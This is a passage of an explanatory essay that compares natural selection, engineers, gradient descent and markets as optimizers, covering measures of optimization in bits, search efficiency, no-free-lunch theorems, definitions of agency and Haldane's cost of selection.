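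An imperfect test greatly reduces how much selection can achieve. In *Common Selection Scenarios*, Gwern calculates the expected gain by multiplying the expected score of the best candidate by the test's correlation with true quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten billion people is about 6.4 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer's true quality is on average only 3.2 standard deviations above average. About one person in 1,500 is that good, so the selection achieves about 10.5 bits of optimization instead of the 33 bits possible with a perfect test.

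One-shot selection could never have produced living things. If all of Yudkowsky's 10⁴⁴ experiments had been independent random draws, the best would have scored about 146 bits. At two bits per letter, that is enough to specify 73 letters of DNA. A single gene often has a thousand or more, although not every letter matters.

### How inheritance escapes the ceiling

Natural selection is not subject to this limit because each round starts from the winners of the previous one. If every round tests n candidates, adds log₂ n bits and loses nothing, then t rounds produce t × log₂ n bits. Ten rounds of 1,024 candidates therefore produce 100 bits, whereas testing the same 10,240 candidates in a single round produces only about 13.3.

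The lock with 23 letter wheels is an extreme case. Specifying its phrase takes 108 bits, but about 600 guesses are enough to find it if each correct letter stays fixed. The method depends on partial credit. If the lock gives no sign until all 23 letters are right, inheritance doesn't help because there is no progress to pass on to the next round. Organisms have the same problem evolving wheels, because a half-built wheel gives no advantage.

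Each round also needs new variation. Selecting among a thousand exact copies of the last winner adds nothing, and imperfect copies may lose some of what earlier rounds gained. These limits determine how many bits natural selection can add per generation.

Combining the best parts of different candidates is another way past the ceiling. Suppose a candidate's quality is the sum of k independent parts that vary equally, and each part can be scored separately. tsvibt's *The power of selection* shows that combining the best version of each part gets √k times as far above average as picking the best whole candidate. The best of 100 candidates is typically 2.5 standard deviations above average, or about 7 bits. With four parts, the best combination from the same 100 candidates reaches 5 standard deviations, or about 22 bits. Sexual reproduction also combines parts from different ancestors, but it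 shuffles them at random instead of choosing the best of each.

### Efficiency as a ratio of costs

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure of efficiency that avoids dividing bits by resources. They compare the cost of a search with what blind search would have cost:

K = log₁₀ (τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the expected cost for an organism to reach its goal, and τ_blind is the expected cost for a random walk with the same available moves, constraints and cost per move. Both costs can be in seconds, joules or any other unit, as long as they use the same one. An organism that does no better than chance has a K of zero. Each additional unit of K is a tenfold reduction in expected cost relative to the random walk, or 3.32 bits.

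This fixes the problem with Yudkowsky's two minds. If a guess takes one operation, the 40-bit mind has a K of almost zero and the 80-bit mind has a K of nearly 12. Exhaustive search, which scores highest when only the outcome counts, also has a K close to zero.

One of the paper's two biological cases is a soil amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometers away, about ten times its own length. Measurements of how amoebas wander suggest that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover that distance. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so K is between 2.2 and 2.3. Another common formula for random walks halves the random-walk time, which lowers K by 0.3.

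The other case is a flatworm whose head disintegrates in a solution of barium chloride. By day 37, the worm has grown a new head that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 genes differ in activity between the new head and a normal one. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires changing exactly the right ten of them, which leaves 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. That gives a K of about 21, or 70 bits.

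Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative because more than ten genes may be involved, but it assumes that only one combination works. If one in a billion combinations worked, the stem cells would find one by chance in about 34 years, and K would be 2.5. K would rise above the original estimate, to about 38, if the blind search had to choose ten from all 138,026 of the worm's known coding sequences. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as reliable as its model of blind search, and see an advantage in having to state the assumptions, but their figures don't show that a flatworm searches better than an amoeba.

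K also doesn't distinguish a system that searches for a solution from one that already has it. If the worm's ancestors evolved a ready-made response to such chemicals, most of the 37 days went into growing a head rather than searching. *Optimization* suggests counting the earlier optimization that went into making the system, which would address this problem. For a flatworm, that would be even harder to estimate than K.

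Natural selection can be extremely efficient compared with blind search, as measured by K, and still be inefficient compared with an engineer. Suppose some feature of an organism is worth 500 bits, and natural selection found it in 10⁴⁴ trials. Blind search would need about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ trials, so K is about 106.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that averaging efficiency over all possible problems can't identify the best searcher in general. If the sets of candidates and scores are finite, and every way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely, then any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average after the same number of tests. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates the result: a method that beats blind search on one set of problems must do worse than blind search, on average, on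 all the others.

For example, if each of three boxes contains either a coin or nothing, there are eight possible arrangements. Anna opens the left box and then the middle one. Ben opens the middle box and chooses the next based on what he finds. Both find at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements. Choosing the second box this way doesn't help Ben, because he can't learn anything about the other boxes from the contents of the first.

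Real problems usually have more structure. Two genomes that differ by one letter, for example, tend to have similar fitness. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) reports the common objection that the set of all possible problems includes many that would never arise in practice. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that over a set of equally likely problems, all methods tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. Shuffling fitness among genomes would destroy the resemblance between neighbors, so the problems natural selection faces are very unlikely to meet this condition.

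The theorem's other assumptions don't fit natural selection well either. The same mutation often occurs many times, so natural selection tests it repeatedly. Foxes and rabbits also change each other's problems as they evolve. *Social Algorithms* (2018) notes that Wolpert and Macready themselves found in 2005 that some methods can be better than others under coevolution.

The theorem therefore means that any claim about whether engineers or natural selection are more efficient must specify a class of problems. It does not imply that the two are equally efficient. One of Yudkowsky's commenters points out that, for this reason, his definition of intelligence as efficient optimization across domains can't cover all domains. An engineer may search more efficiently for designs for bridges and jet engines, while bacteria may evolve a new way to digest a pollutant sooner than an engineer could find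 one. An overall ranking depends on how much weight each problem gets.

### Choosing a unit

Even on a single problem, which searcher is more efficient can depend on the unit used to measure search. When Kasparov played Deep Blue, he considered about two positions a second, by Yudkowsky's estimate. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second (Yudkowsky gives two billion), so Kasparov was far more efficient per position. But a human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses that can each fire around 100 times a second, or about 10¹⁶ signals in total. Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, a second. If each signal or FLOP counts as one operation, Deep Blue was almost a million times more efficient per operation. The comparison is rough, since a synaptic signal is not a FLOP and Kasparov's brain was not working only on chess.

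Every unit for measuring how much search natural selection did leaves something out. Counting generations gives the number of steps that had to happen in sequence, but not how many organisms took part. It also leaves out learning within a lifetime, which Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* puts at billions of steps for a human. Counting organisms gives a bacterium the same weight as a whale. FLOP work as a measure for brains and computers but not for plants. Energy applies to everything, but a total doesn't separate the energy used to try out new designs from the energy used to keep organisms alive.

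The best-known estimate in FLOP comes from a 2020 report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who wanted a generous guess at the computation needed to develop advanced AI. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴ each. Cotra rounds the roughly one billion years since the first neurons down to 10¹⁶ seconds:

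10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

We can compare this with the last 400 years of human history, roughly the period in which Yudkowsky thinks people have really been accumulating knowledge. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so seven billion people perform about 7 × 10²⁴ per second, nearly as much as all those ancestors combined. The table uses that population for the whole 400 years, which makes the human totals too high. It also assumes generations of one month for the ancestors and 25 years for humans.

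| Unit of cost | Evolution since the first neurons | Humanity over 400 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1 billion | 400 | 2.5 million |
| Generations | 12 billion | 16 | 750 million |
| Years lived by all individuals | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| FLOP in brains | 10⁴¹ | 9 × 10³⁴ | 1 million |

Humanity used less than evolution in every unit, but the ratio between them is hundreds of billions of times larger in years lived than in FLOP. These figures measure only the resources used, and the two processes produced very different things with them.

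For evolution's older inventions, the choice of unit reverses the ranking. Photosynthesis and ATP synthase evolved before any animal had neurons, so by Cotra's method they took zero FLOP. An engineer who designs a better solar cell, with a computer or just by thinking, looks infinitely less efficient by comparison. Measured in years or organisms, photosynthesis took far more search than the solar cell.

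Sempere objects that Cotra counts the animals' brains but not their surroundings. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating an environment, which might take much more computation. A commenter on the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor”* replies that very simple games, played for an enormously long time, might be enough.

Energy provides a check on Cotra's figure. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* converts energy into FLOP at the efficiency of the human body or brain, and gets upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, both somewhat below Cotra's estimate. An earlier approach assumed the greatest efficiency that physics allows, and its limit was 10,000 to a million times higher, so the result depends heavily on the conversion rate.

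A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defines a resource as something that is useful for several goals and that, once spent on one, is no longer available for the others. The definition is meant for agents with goals and fits natural selection badly. Natural selection has no other goals that nematodes could serve, so it can't waste them in this sense. An engineer who copies its method does spend resources, because the computers, money and time could have been used for something else.

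## Whether a selection process and an agent optimize in the same sense

Comparing natural selection with an engineer by bits or by resources used makes sense only if both are doing the same kind of thing. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that the word "optimization" covers two kinds of activity. In selection, a process tries a candidate, evaluates it, and can then discard it and try another. In control, a system gets only one path through the possibilities, and each step affects what it can do next. A cook who tests forty soups before a party and serves the best one is selecting, while a cook who keeps tasting and salting a single pot as the guests wait is controlling.

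Optimization power is easier to measure for selection than for control. For selection, we can compare the chosen candidate with a random one. For control, we have to compare the path the system took with paths it didn't take. Suppose a heat-seeking missile hits its target. If a missile with its fins locked would hit once in 16 shots, the hit represents four bits of optimization. If the baseline is a missile whose fins move at random, which might hit once in 1,024 shots, the same hit represents ten bits. Both are fair descriptions of a missile without guidance, so the measurement depends on which baseline we choose.

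### Four test cases

A thermostat is a controller. It turns on the heating when the room is too cold, without trying several temperatures to see which is best. A guided missile is also a controller if it steers by a formula, even if it has a simple model of where its target is going. Demski isn't sure whether actual missiles work that way.

A chess program is both a selection process and a controller. It selects each move by considering many and rejecting most of them, but it is a controller in the game itself because it can't take back a move. We can therefore rate it by how highly its own evaluation scores its moves or by whether it wins. A program that badly overvalues its knights can do very well by the first standard and still lose.

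Natural selection is harder to classify. Demski considers it obviously selection, but admits that its intermediate results matter, which isn't typical of selection. Someone training a network may not care how bad it is halfway through, provided the final version works, whereas organisms have to survive at every stage. A commenter goes further and argues that natural selection looks mostly like control, because its feedback is poor, each generation has to start from the previous one, it can't go back, and it never delivers a final product.

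Whether a selection process and an agent optimize in the same sense depends on the level at which the process is described. A mutation that kills one bacterium in a flask eliminates one candidate, and the others carry on. But a species has only one history, and if it comes to depend on a food that disappears, it can't return to an earlier version of itself. Biologists can remove this restriction in the laboratory. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can restart evolution from any of them. Engineers do the same with gradient descent when they save copies of a network during training and go back to one after something goes wrong. Markets also have both levels. When a restaurant closes, the city loses one candidate among many, but the owner can't go back to an earlier point and run the business differently.

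Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. If so, a fair comparison has to analyze both sides the same way. For example, if it counts every dead mutant against natural selection, it should also count the sketches an engineer rejected before building a bridge.

### Search, convergence and stored answers

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A chess program is an optimizer by this definition, but a bottle cap isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching. The definition also excludes thermostats, missiles that steer by formula, and plants.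 Demski worries about leaving out systems like plants, which achieve complicated things without any visible search.

Read literally, this definition also excludes natural selection, because nothing in nature contains a written statement of fitness and checks organisms against it. Gradient descent qualifies, since the training program contains the loss function. A market has no objective of its own, although the firms in it may have one.

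In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint identifies optimization by how a system's state changes, regardless of what is inside the system. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from 1. If someone changes the estimate to 5 mid-run, the program still ends at about 1.414.

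The basin excludes some numbers, although Flint says that any number will do. With the essay's step size of 0.001, changing the estimate to −1 makes the program converge to −1.414. Changing it to 100 makes each step overshoot by more than the last, so the program never converges.

Under this definition, a ball rolling into a valley is a weak optimizing system. A ball with a robot looking after it is a stronger one, because the robot can lift the ball over a fence. A thermostat and its room qualify, but a bottle cap doesn't, because water that gets out doesn't tend to go back in. A tree qualifies because it regrows after someone cuts off a branch. Flint adds that natural selection explains how the tree came to exist but does not drive its growth.

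Gradient descent qualifies as an optimizer within its basin. Natural selection qualifies where it has a stable end point, as in Arthur's example of the sex ratio. If males become rare, the average son has more offspring than the average daughter. Parents who tend to have sons then get more grandchildren, and the ratio moves back toward even. It is much harder to name a small set of targets toward which life as a whole has been moving. In markets, the price of wheat often returns to its usual range after a bad harvest, but which company dominates an industry can depend on accidents.

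The definition has gaps. A program that solves for the minimum algebraically, in one step, has no path to disturb, yet it seems to optimize just as much as gradient descent does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also points out that the definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is the environment.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimizer by when they do the work. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each new problem, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer has learned from many solved problems and goes straight from a new problem to an answer, like a person who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144. Learning takes a lot of work, but each later answer takes little. A direct optimizer can play chess with little more than the rules and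 a lot of computation, while a purely amortized one needs millions of games to learn from. People use both methods, planning when a task is new and relying on habit when it is familiar.

This contrast applies better to the products of selection than to the processes. Gradient descent searches for good parameters once, and the trained network then reuses the result. Natural selection likewise produces an instinct once, and many generations use it. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* gives the example of a child who stubs a toe. A child trying to maximize descendants would have to work out how foot injuries affect their chances of having children decades later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need this calculation, because natural selection has already favored children with that dislike.

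According to the essay, natural selection also had an easier problem to solve than an agent does. An agent has to predict consequences, which is often impossible far ahead. A selection process doesn't need to predict them because it acts only after they occur, but organisms suffer the harmful ones.

*Optimisation* distinguishes selective from predictive optimization, with gradient descent on Atari games as an example of the first and a program that searches ahead in Connect Four as an example of the second. A commenter asks whether prediction is just selection among hypotheses. Another suggests that a predictive optimizer may have selective parts but must also have beliefs about the world outside itself.

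The table applies all five definitions to the three selection processes. Demski classifies natural selection and gradient descent, and *Optimisation* classifies gradient descent. The other entries follow from the definitions as written.

| Definition | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Market competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection or control | Selection among variants, control for a species | Selection | Selection among firms, control for each firm |
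| Internal search for a represented objective | No | Yes | No, though firms may do it |
| Robust convergence | Where a stable state exists | Within its basin | Often for prices |
| Direct or amortized | Searches once for reusable instincts | Searches once for a reusable network | Favors reusable business routines |
| Selective or predictive | Selective | Selective | Selective, but acting on predictive firms |

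### Measures built for agents

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each turn, the agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. The environments include every one that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

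where the sum runs over all environments μ, V is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

One of their environments is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two coins will show. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that guess wins only 18% of the time, while guessing two wins 81%. An agent that keeps count of the heads and adjusts its guesses will do well in both versions.

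Giving simple environments more weight is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The measure is also purely theoretical, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that nobody can use it directly on real agents.

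Natural selection is hard to treat as the agent in this framework. To play the coin game, it would need a population of players, a way for them to reproduce, and a mutation rate. Supplying these means writing a genetic algorithm, and the score would apply only to that program. The framework also gives the agent one history in each environment, so it gets only one attempt at a game that a single wrong move ends for good, while a population of a million bacteria would get a million attempts. Legg and Hutter don't consider success through many attempts very intelligent, since trying a vast number of solutions may eventually work without much intelligence.

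Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device. A device description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs, while an agent description gives a goal. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behavior under the agent descriptions taken together, and D is its probability under the device descriptions. If A is 1 in 50 and D is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the system is an agent is about 95%.

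A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws than by a goal of reaching the ground. A thermostat is borderline, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves in the game of Go, is a huge list of numbers, but its goal of winning takes only a few words to state, so it counts as an agent even when it plays without any search. Hubinger and colleagues' definition gives the opposite result.

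Natural selection resembles the thermostat. The rule "each type grows in proportion to its number of surviving offspring" is about as short as the goal "raise average fitness", and the two often give the same predictions. When the predictions differ, the rule's are correct, so the evidence favors calling natural selection a device.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better we can predict behavior by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice. For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and walks left or right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. If it always does, it scores one bit, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

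One test of the measure used a small grid where a simulated player tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Widening the goal from one square to four lowered an ideal player's score, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed higher when the algorithm could instead search for whatever goal best explained the player's behavior, because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those counted.

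For natural selection, the score depends on which event we treat as the decision. Suppose a bacterial population has one variant that does better in warm water and another that does better in cold, and the water is equally likely to be warm or cold. If the decision is which variant dominates after 1,000 generations, and the better one does so 80% of the time, the population scores 0.28 bits, the same as the mouse. If we instead treat which of the two mutations occurs as the decision, the score is zero, because neither mutation is more likely in the water where it would help. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables.

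Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects and it could learn about the change. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, most trained game-playing networks count as agents only when combined with their training process, because they would change their behavior only if someone retrained them.

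Natural selection does better on this test. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest horizon, which used to lead them to the sea but on a built-up beach leads them to the hotels. The hatchlings don't adjust, but their descendants might after many generations, if the population survives. Natural selection acting on turtles is therefore closer to being an agent, in this sense, than a crawling hatchling is, even though selection has no foresight.

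Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score measures only how well a model fits the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle. Not all of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are convincing. They object that in a grid without cheese, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese, but MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a mouse in that grid a score of zero, which seems right.

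The example of two mice competing for one piece of cheese is stronger. The measure treats a mouse as the only one making choices. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. In natural selection, which traits are best very often depends on the traits of other organisms.

### Whether natural selection maximizes anything

The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that natural selection does not in general maximize anything. He is fairly sympathetic to treating an organism as an agent whose traits serve its survival and reproduction. Treating natural selection itself as an agent is harder to defend, because its most obvious goal would be to increase a population's average fitness, which can fall even when selection is operating normally.

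This can happen when fitness is frequency-dependent, meaning that how well a type does depends on how common it and its rivals are. Some yeast cells release an enzyme that digests sugar outside the cell, and most of the digested sugar drifts away to their neighbors. Suppose a fraction x of the cells make the enzyme, and that making it costs a cell one offspring. With invented numbers, the average cell of each type leaves this many offspring:

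- Makers: 1 + 3x
- Non-makers: 2 + 3x
- Whole population: 2 + 2x

Non-makers always do better by one offspring, so they spread. But everyone depends on the makers, so the average falls.

| Generation | Makers | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.80 |
| 5 | 72% | 3.44 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.70 |
| 18 | 0.6% | 2.01 |

If the objective is the average number of offspring, selection has pushed this population almost to the bottom of the ranking, and the worst outcome scores zero bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Mean relative fitness doesn't work as the objective either. It divides each type's offspring by the population average, so it is always exactly 1 and selection can't increase it.

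The usual reply is that natural selection optimizes locally. In every generation, the non-makers left more offspring than the makers, so selection favored them because they did better at the time, even though the population's average fitness fell as they spread.

The reply works well when a trait's benefit depends little on how common the trait is. Suppose one type leaves two offspring each and another leaves three, however common each type is. If the population starts evenly split, the average is 2.5. In the next generation, 60% belong to the better type and the average is 2.6. The gain of 0.1 equals the variance in offspring number, 0.25, divided by the original average. This is the simplest form of a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Many traits roughly fit this case. A streamlined body helps a fish swim about equally well whether or not other fish have one,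 so it makes sense to compare natural selection with an engineer on streamlining.

A series of local improvements doesn't always produce an overall improvement, because types can beat each other in a circle. In side-blotched lizards, males with orange throats take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones.

As Arthur points out, a population can also be stable without reproducing as much as possible. Selection tends to keep the sex ratio near even, and that ratio is a robust target in Flint's sense, but a herd of cattle with fewer bulls would produce more calves.

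Ordinary gradient descent mostly avoids this problem, because the loss function stays the same while the parameters change. It arises when two networks train against each other, because each one's loss depends on what the other has learned. Firms can end up like the yeast if advertising only takes customers from rivals. A firm that raises its spending gains at first, but the others follow and they all earn less.

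### When agents take part in selection

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) lists natural, artificial and sexual selection as three mechanisms that shape the living world. In artificial and sexual selection, agents do some of the choosing.

A dairy breeder chooses which animals reproduce but doesn't design them. Mutation and the shuffling of genes supply the variation. Breeders used to select bulls by actual results, waiting several years to see how much milk a bull's daughters gave. Since about 2009, many have used a model to rank young bulls by their DNA before the bulls have any daughters. The objective is the same, but selection now relies more on prediction.

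Mate choice involves less foresight. A peahen compares several males and picks one, often one with an impressive train, but there is no reason to think she is planning for healthy grandchildren. Her taste is itself a result of selection and is still subject to it. It also changes the objective for males, because a large train that makes it harder to escape a tiger can still help a male leave more offspring if enough females like it.

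In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, an agent supplies the variation. A language model reads earlier programs and proposes changes to them, an automatic test scores the results, and the system keeps promising programs for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The model uses what it has learned about useful code to predict which changes will help, but the system still selects programs by their actual test results.

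One way to divide the credit in such a system is to measure it in bits. Suppose one in a million random edits would improve a program, compared with one in a hundred of the model's proposals. Finding an improvement then counts as about 19.9 bits of optimization relative to random edits. The model's better guesses account for 13.3 of these bits, and testing and discarding the failures accounts for the other 6.6. The model needs 10,000 times fewer attempts, so it saves money as long as proposing and testing one of its changes costs less than 10,000 times as much as making and testing a random edit. This calculation leaves out the cost of training the model, and the model's 13.3 bits include whatever it learned from code people had already written.

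## How much natural selection can achieve per generation

Natural selection builds on its earlier results, so what it achieves in the long run depends on how much it adds per generation. Biologists have tried to calculate that amount since the 1950s. They have reached answers ranging from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits, partly because they count different things.

### Selection as reweighting

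Suppose 20% of the snails in a meadow have striped shells and 80% have plain ones, and each snail inherits its pattern from a single parent. Striped snails leave three surviving offspring on average, and plain snails leave two. The average for the whole population is 2.2, so striped snails make up 0.2 × 3 / 2.2 of the next generation, or about 27%. In general, if a type has share p and fitness w, and the average fitness is w̄, its next share is

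q = p × w / w̄

*Selection As Noisy Channel* (2026) points out that selection changes each type's share of the population according to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having flu and an 80% chance of having a cold. The patient then develops a symptom that 30% of flu patients and 20% of cold patients get. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of flu rises to 27%. A type's share corresponds to the doctor's initial probability for an illness, and its fitness corresponds to the chance that a patient with that illness gets the symptom. Wealth moves between betting strategies by the same rule.

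The rule of reweighting genomes by fitness assumes that offspring are copies of their parents. Sexual reproduction breaks up genomes and makes new combinations, so reweighting alone doesn't give each genome's share of the next generation.

The snails' new shares have a KL divergence of about 0.022 bits from the old ones. When fitness differences are small, this divergence, measured in nats, is about half the variance in relative fitness. Doubling the differences therefore quadruples the divergence, and if all individuals are identical, it is zero. Baez (2017) states the relationship another way in *Information Geometry (Part 16)*, where the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness.

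Baez offers this as a version of Fisher's theorem, which links that variance to the growth of average fitness. Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change that selection causes directly, so average fitness can still fall if the environment gets worse. Baez's version describes how fast the mix of types changes, so it holds even when average fitness falls.

### Haldane's cost

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant with a better one. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) retraces the argument. Suppose a share p of a population of N individuals carries a variant that improves survival by a small fraction s. Among the others, about s(1 − p)N die who would have survived with the variant. Haldane called these selective deaths. Having fewer offspring counts in the same way as dying.

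The variant's share grows by about sp(1 − p) per generation. Dividing the deaths by this growth gives the number of deaths per unit of progress:

s(1 − p)N / sp(1 − p) = N / p

The strength of selection, s, cancels. Adding up N / p as the share rises from its starting value p₀ to 1 gives the total:

N × (−ln p₀)

If one individual in 10,000 carries the variant at the start, the total number of selective deaths is 9.2 times the population size. With a 1% advantage, the variant takes about 1,840 generations to spread to all but one individual in 10,000. With a 0.1% advantage, it takes ten times as long, but each generation has a tenth as many selective deaths, so the total is the same.

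The cost in bits is −log₂ p₀, or 13.3. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same value for picking a carrier at random from the original population.

Haldane adjusted the figure for organisms with two copies of each gene and settled on about 30 times the population size as a cautious estimate. He also guessed that no more than about 10% of deaths could be selective over the long run. Dividing 30 by 0.1 gives 300 generations per replacement. When biologists later found that proteins had changed faster than this, the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the changes were neutral, neither helping nor harming the organism.

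Matheson and colleagues accept Haldane's count of deaths but not his speed limit. Haldane had compared the population with an ideal individual carrying every beneficial variant, who probably never existed. In 1970 Warren Ewens instead used the fittest individual likely to be alive. This reduced the minimum gap between replacements from 300 generations to about 20 for variants with a 1% advantage.

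The rate of replacement is still limited because organisms can have only so many offspring. If each adult leaves k offspring that would all survive without selection, and each new variant starts at frequency p₀, replacements can occur at most once every −ln p₀ / ln k generations. Haldane's 10% corresponds to a k of 1.1, so variants that start at one in 10,000 can replace existing ones at most once every 97 generations. If k is 2, the minimum gap is 13 generations.

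Matheson and colleagues measured how many deaths are selective in practice using an experiment on thale cress, a small weed, with 517 genotypes in eight combinations of location, water and crowding. Between 8.5% and 95% of deaths were selective, and the share was highest in dry, crowded pots in Madrid. Wild plants probably lose more seedlings to chance, and mammals have far fewer offspring to lose. Still, the results make a general ceiling of 10% look doubtful. Matheson and colleagues conclude that no single formula gives the speed limit for every species. When a tree dies, for example, it leaves a gap in which saplings can grow, so the effect of one death depends on what happens at other stages of life.

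### The one-bit limit

Fixing the variant requires 13.3 bits of selection and takes at least 13.3 generations when k is 2, or at most one bit per generation. The general limit is log₂ k bits per generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, k is 8, so selection supplies at most three bits. This limit applies to the species as a whole, because the same deaths must account for selection on every variant.

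Kimura used similar reasoning in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that a genome would arise by chance, and showed that it accumulates in proportion to the fitness lost while better variants spread. He put that loss at 0.199 nats per generation, or about 0.29 bits. He estimated that around 10⁸ bits had accumulated since the start of the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago.

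Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* tried to derive a limit on complexity from the speed limit. In mammals, each DNA letter has about a 1 in 100 million chance of being miscopied in each generation. Selection must remove harmful errors as fast as they arise, and Yudkowsky assumed that removing each one takes one death. A mild mutation that kills only one carrier in 10,000 still causes a death eventually, after spreading to about 10,000 carriers. Every letter that matters therefore requires the same amount of selection.

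Yudkowsky reasoned that one bit of selection per generation could protect about 100 million letters of a mammal's DNA from mutation, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, so nearly all of it would have to be junk.

Yudkowsky checked the argument with a simulation in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half of all the children survived. With a 10% chance of mutation at each site, the theory predicted that the population could maintain 10 bits, but it maintained about 20. A reader, Wei Dai, rewrote the program to run faster and tried a mutation rate of 0.5% in a genome of 1,000 sites. The theory predicted about 200 working sites, but the simulated population maintained about 947.

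The difference came from sexual reproduction. Another commenter removed it from the program and got 6 bits at a mutation rate of 10%, 12 to 13 bits at 5%, and 27 bits at 2.5%. Each halving of the rate roughly doubled the information, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts.

Yudkowsky explains the probable mistake in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Even if removing a mutation requires a death, one death can remove many mutations. Suppose animals carry an average of 100 harmful mutations each, and random mating leaves most with between 90 and 110. If the half with the most mutations die, the survivors average about 92. The population can then gain eight new mutations per animal each generation without getting worse.

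This spread grows with the square root of the number of mutations. A genome with G sites and a mutation rate of m per site acquires mG new mutations per generation, while selection can remove a number proportional to √G. The largest genome that selection can maintain is therefore proportional to 1/m², not 1/m. At the mammalian mutation rate, this limit is many times the size of the human genome. Without sex, nothing reshuffles the mutations, so selection soon uses up the differences between individuals.

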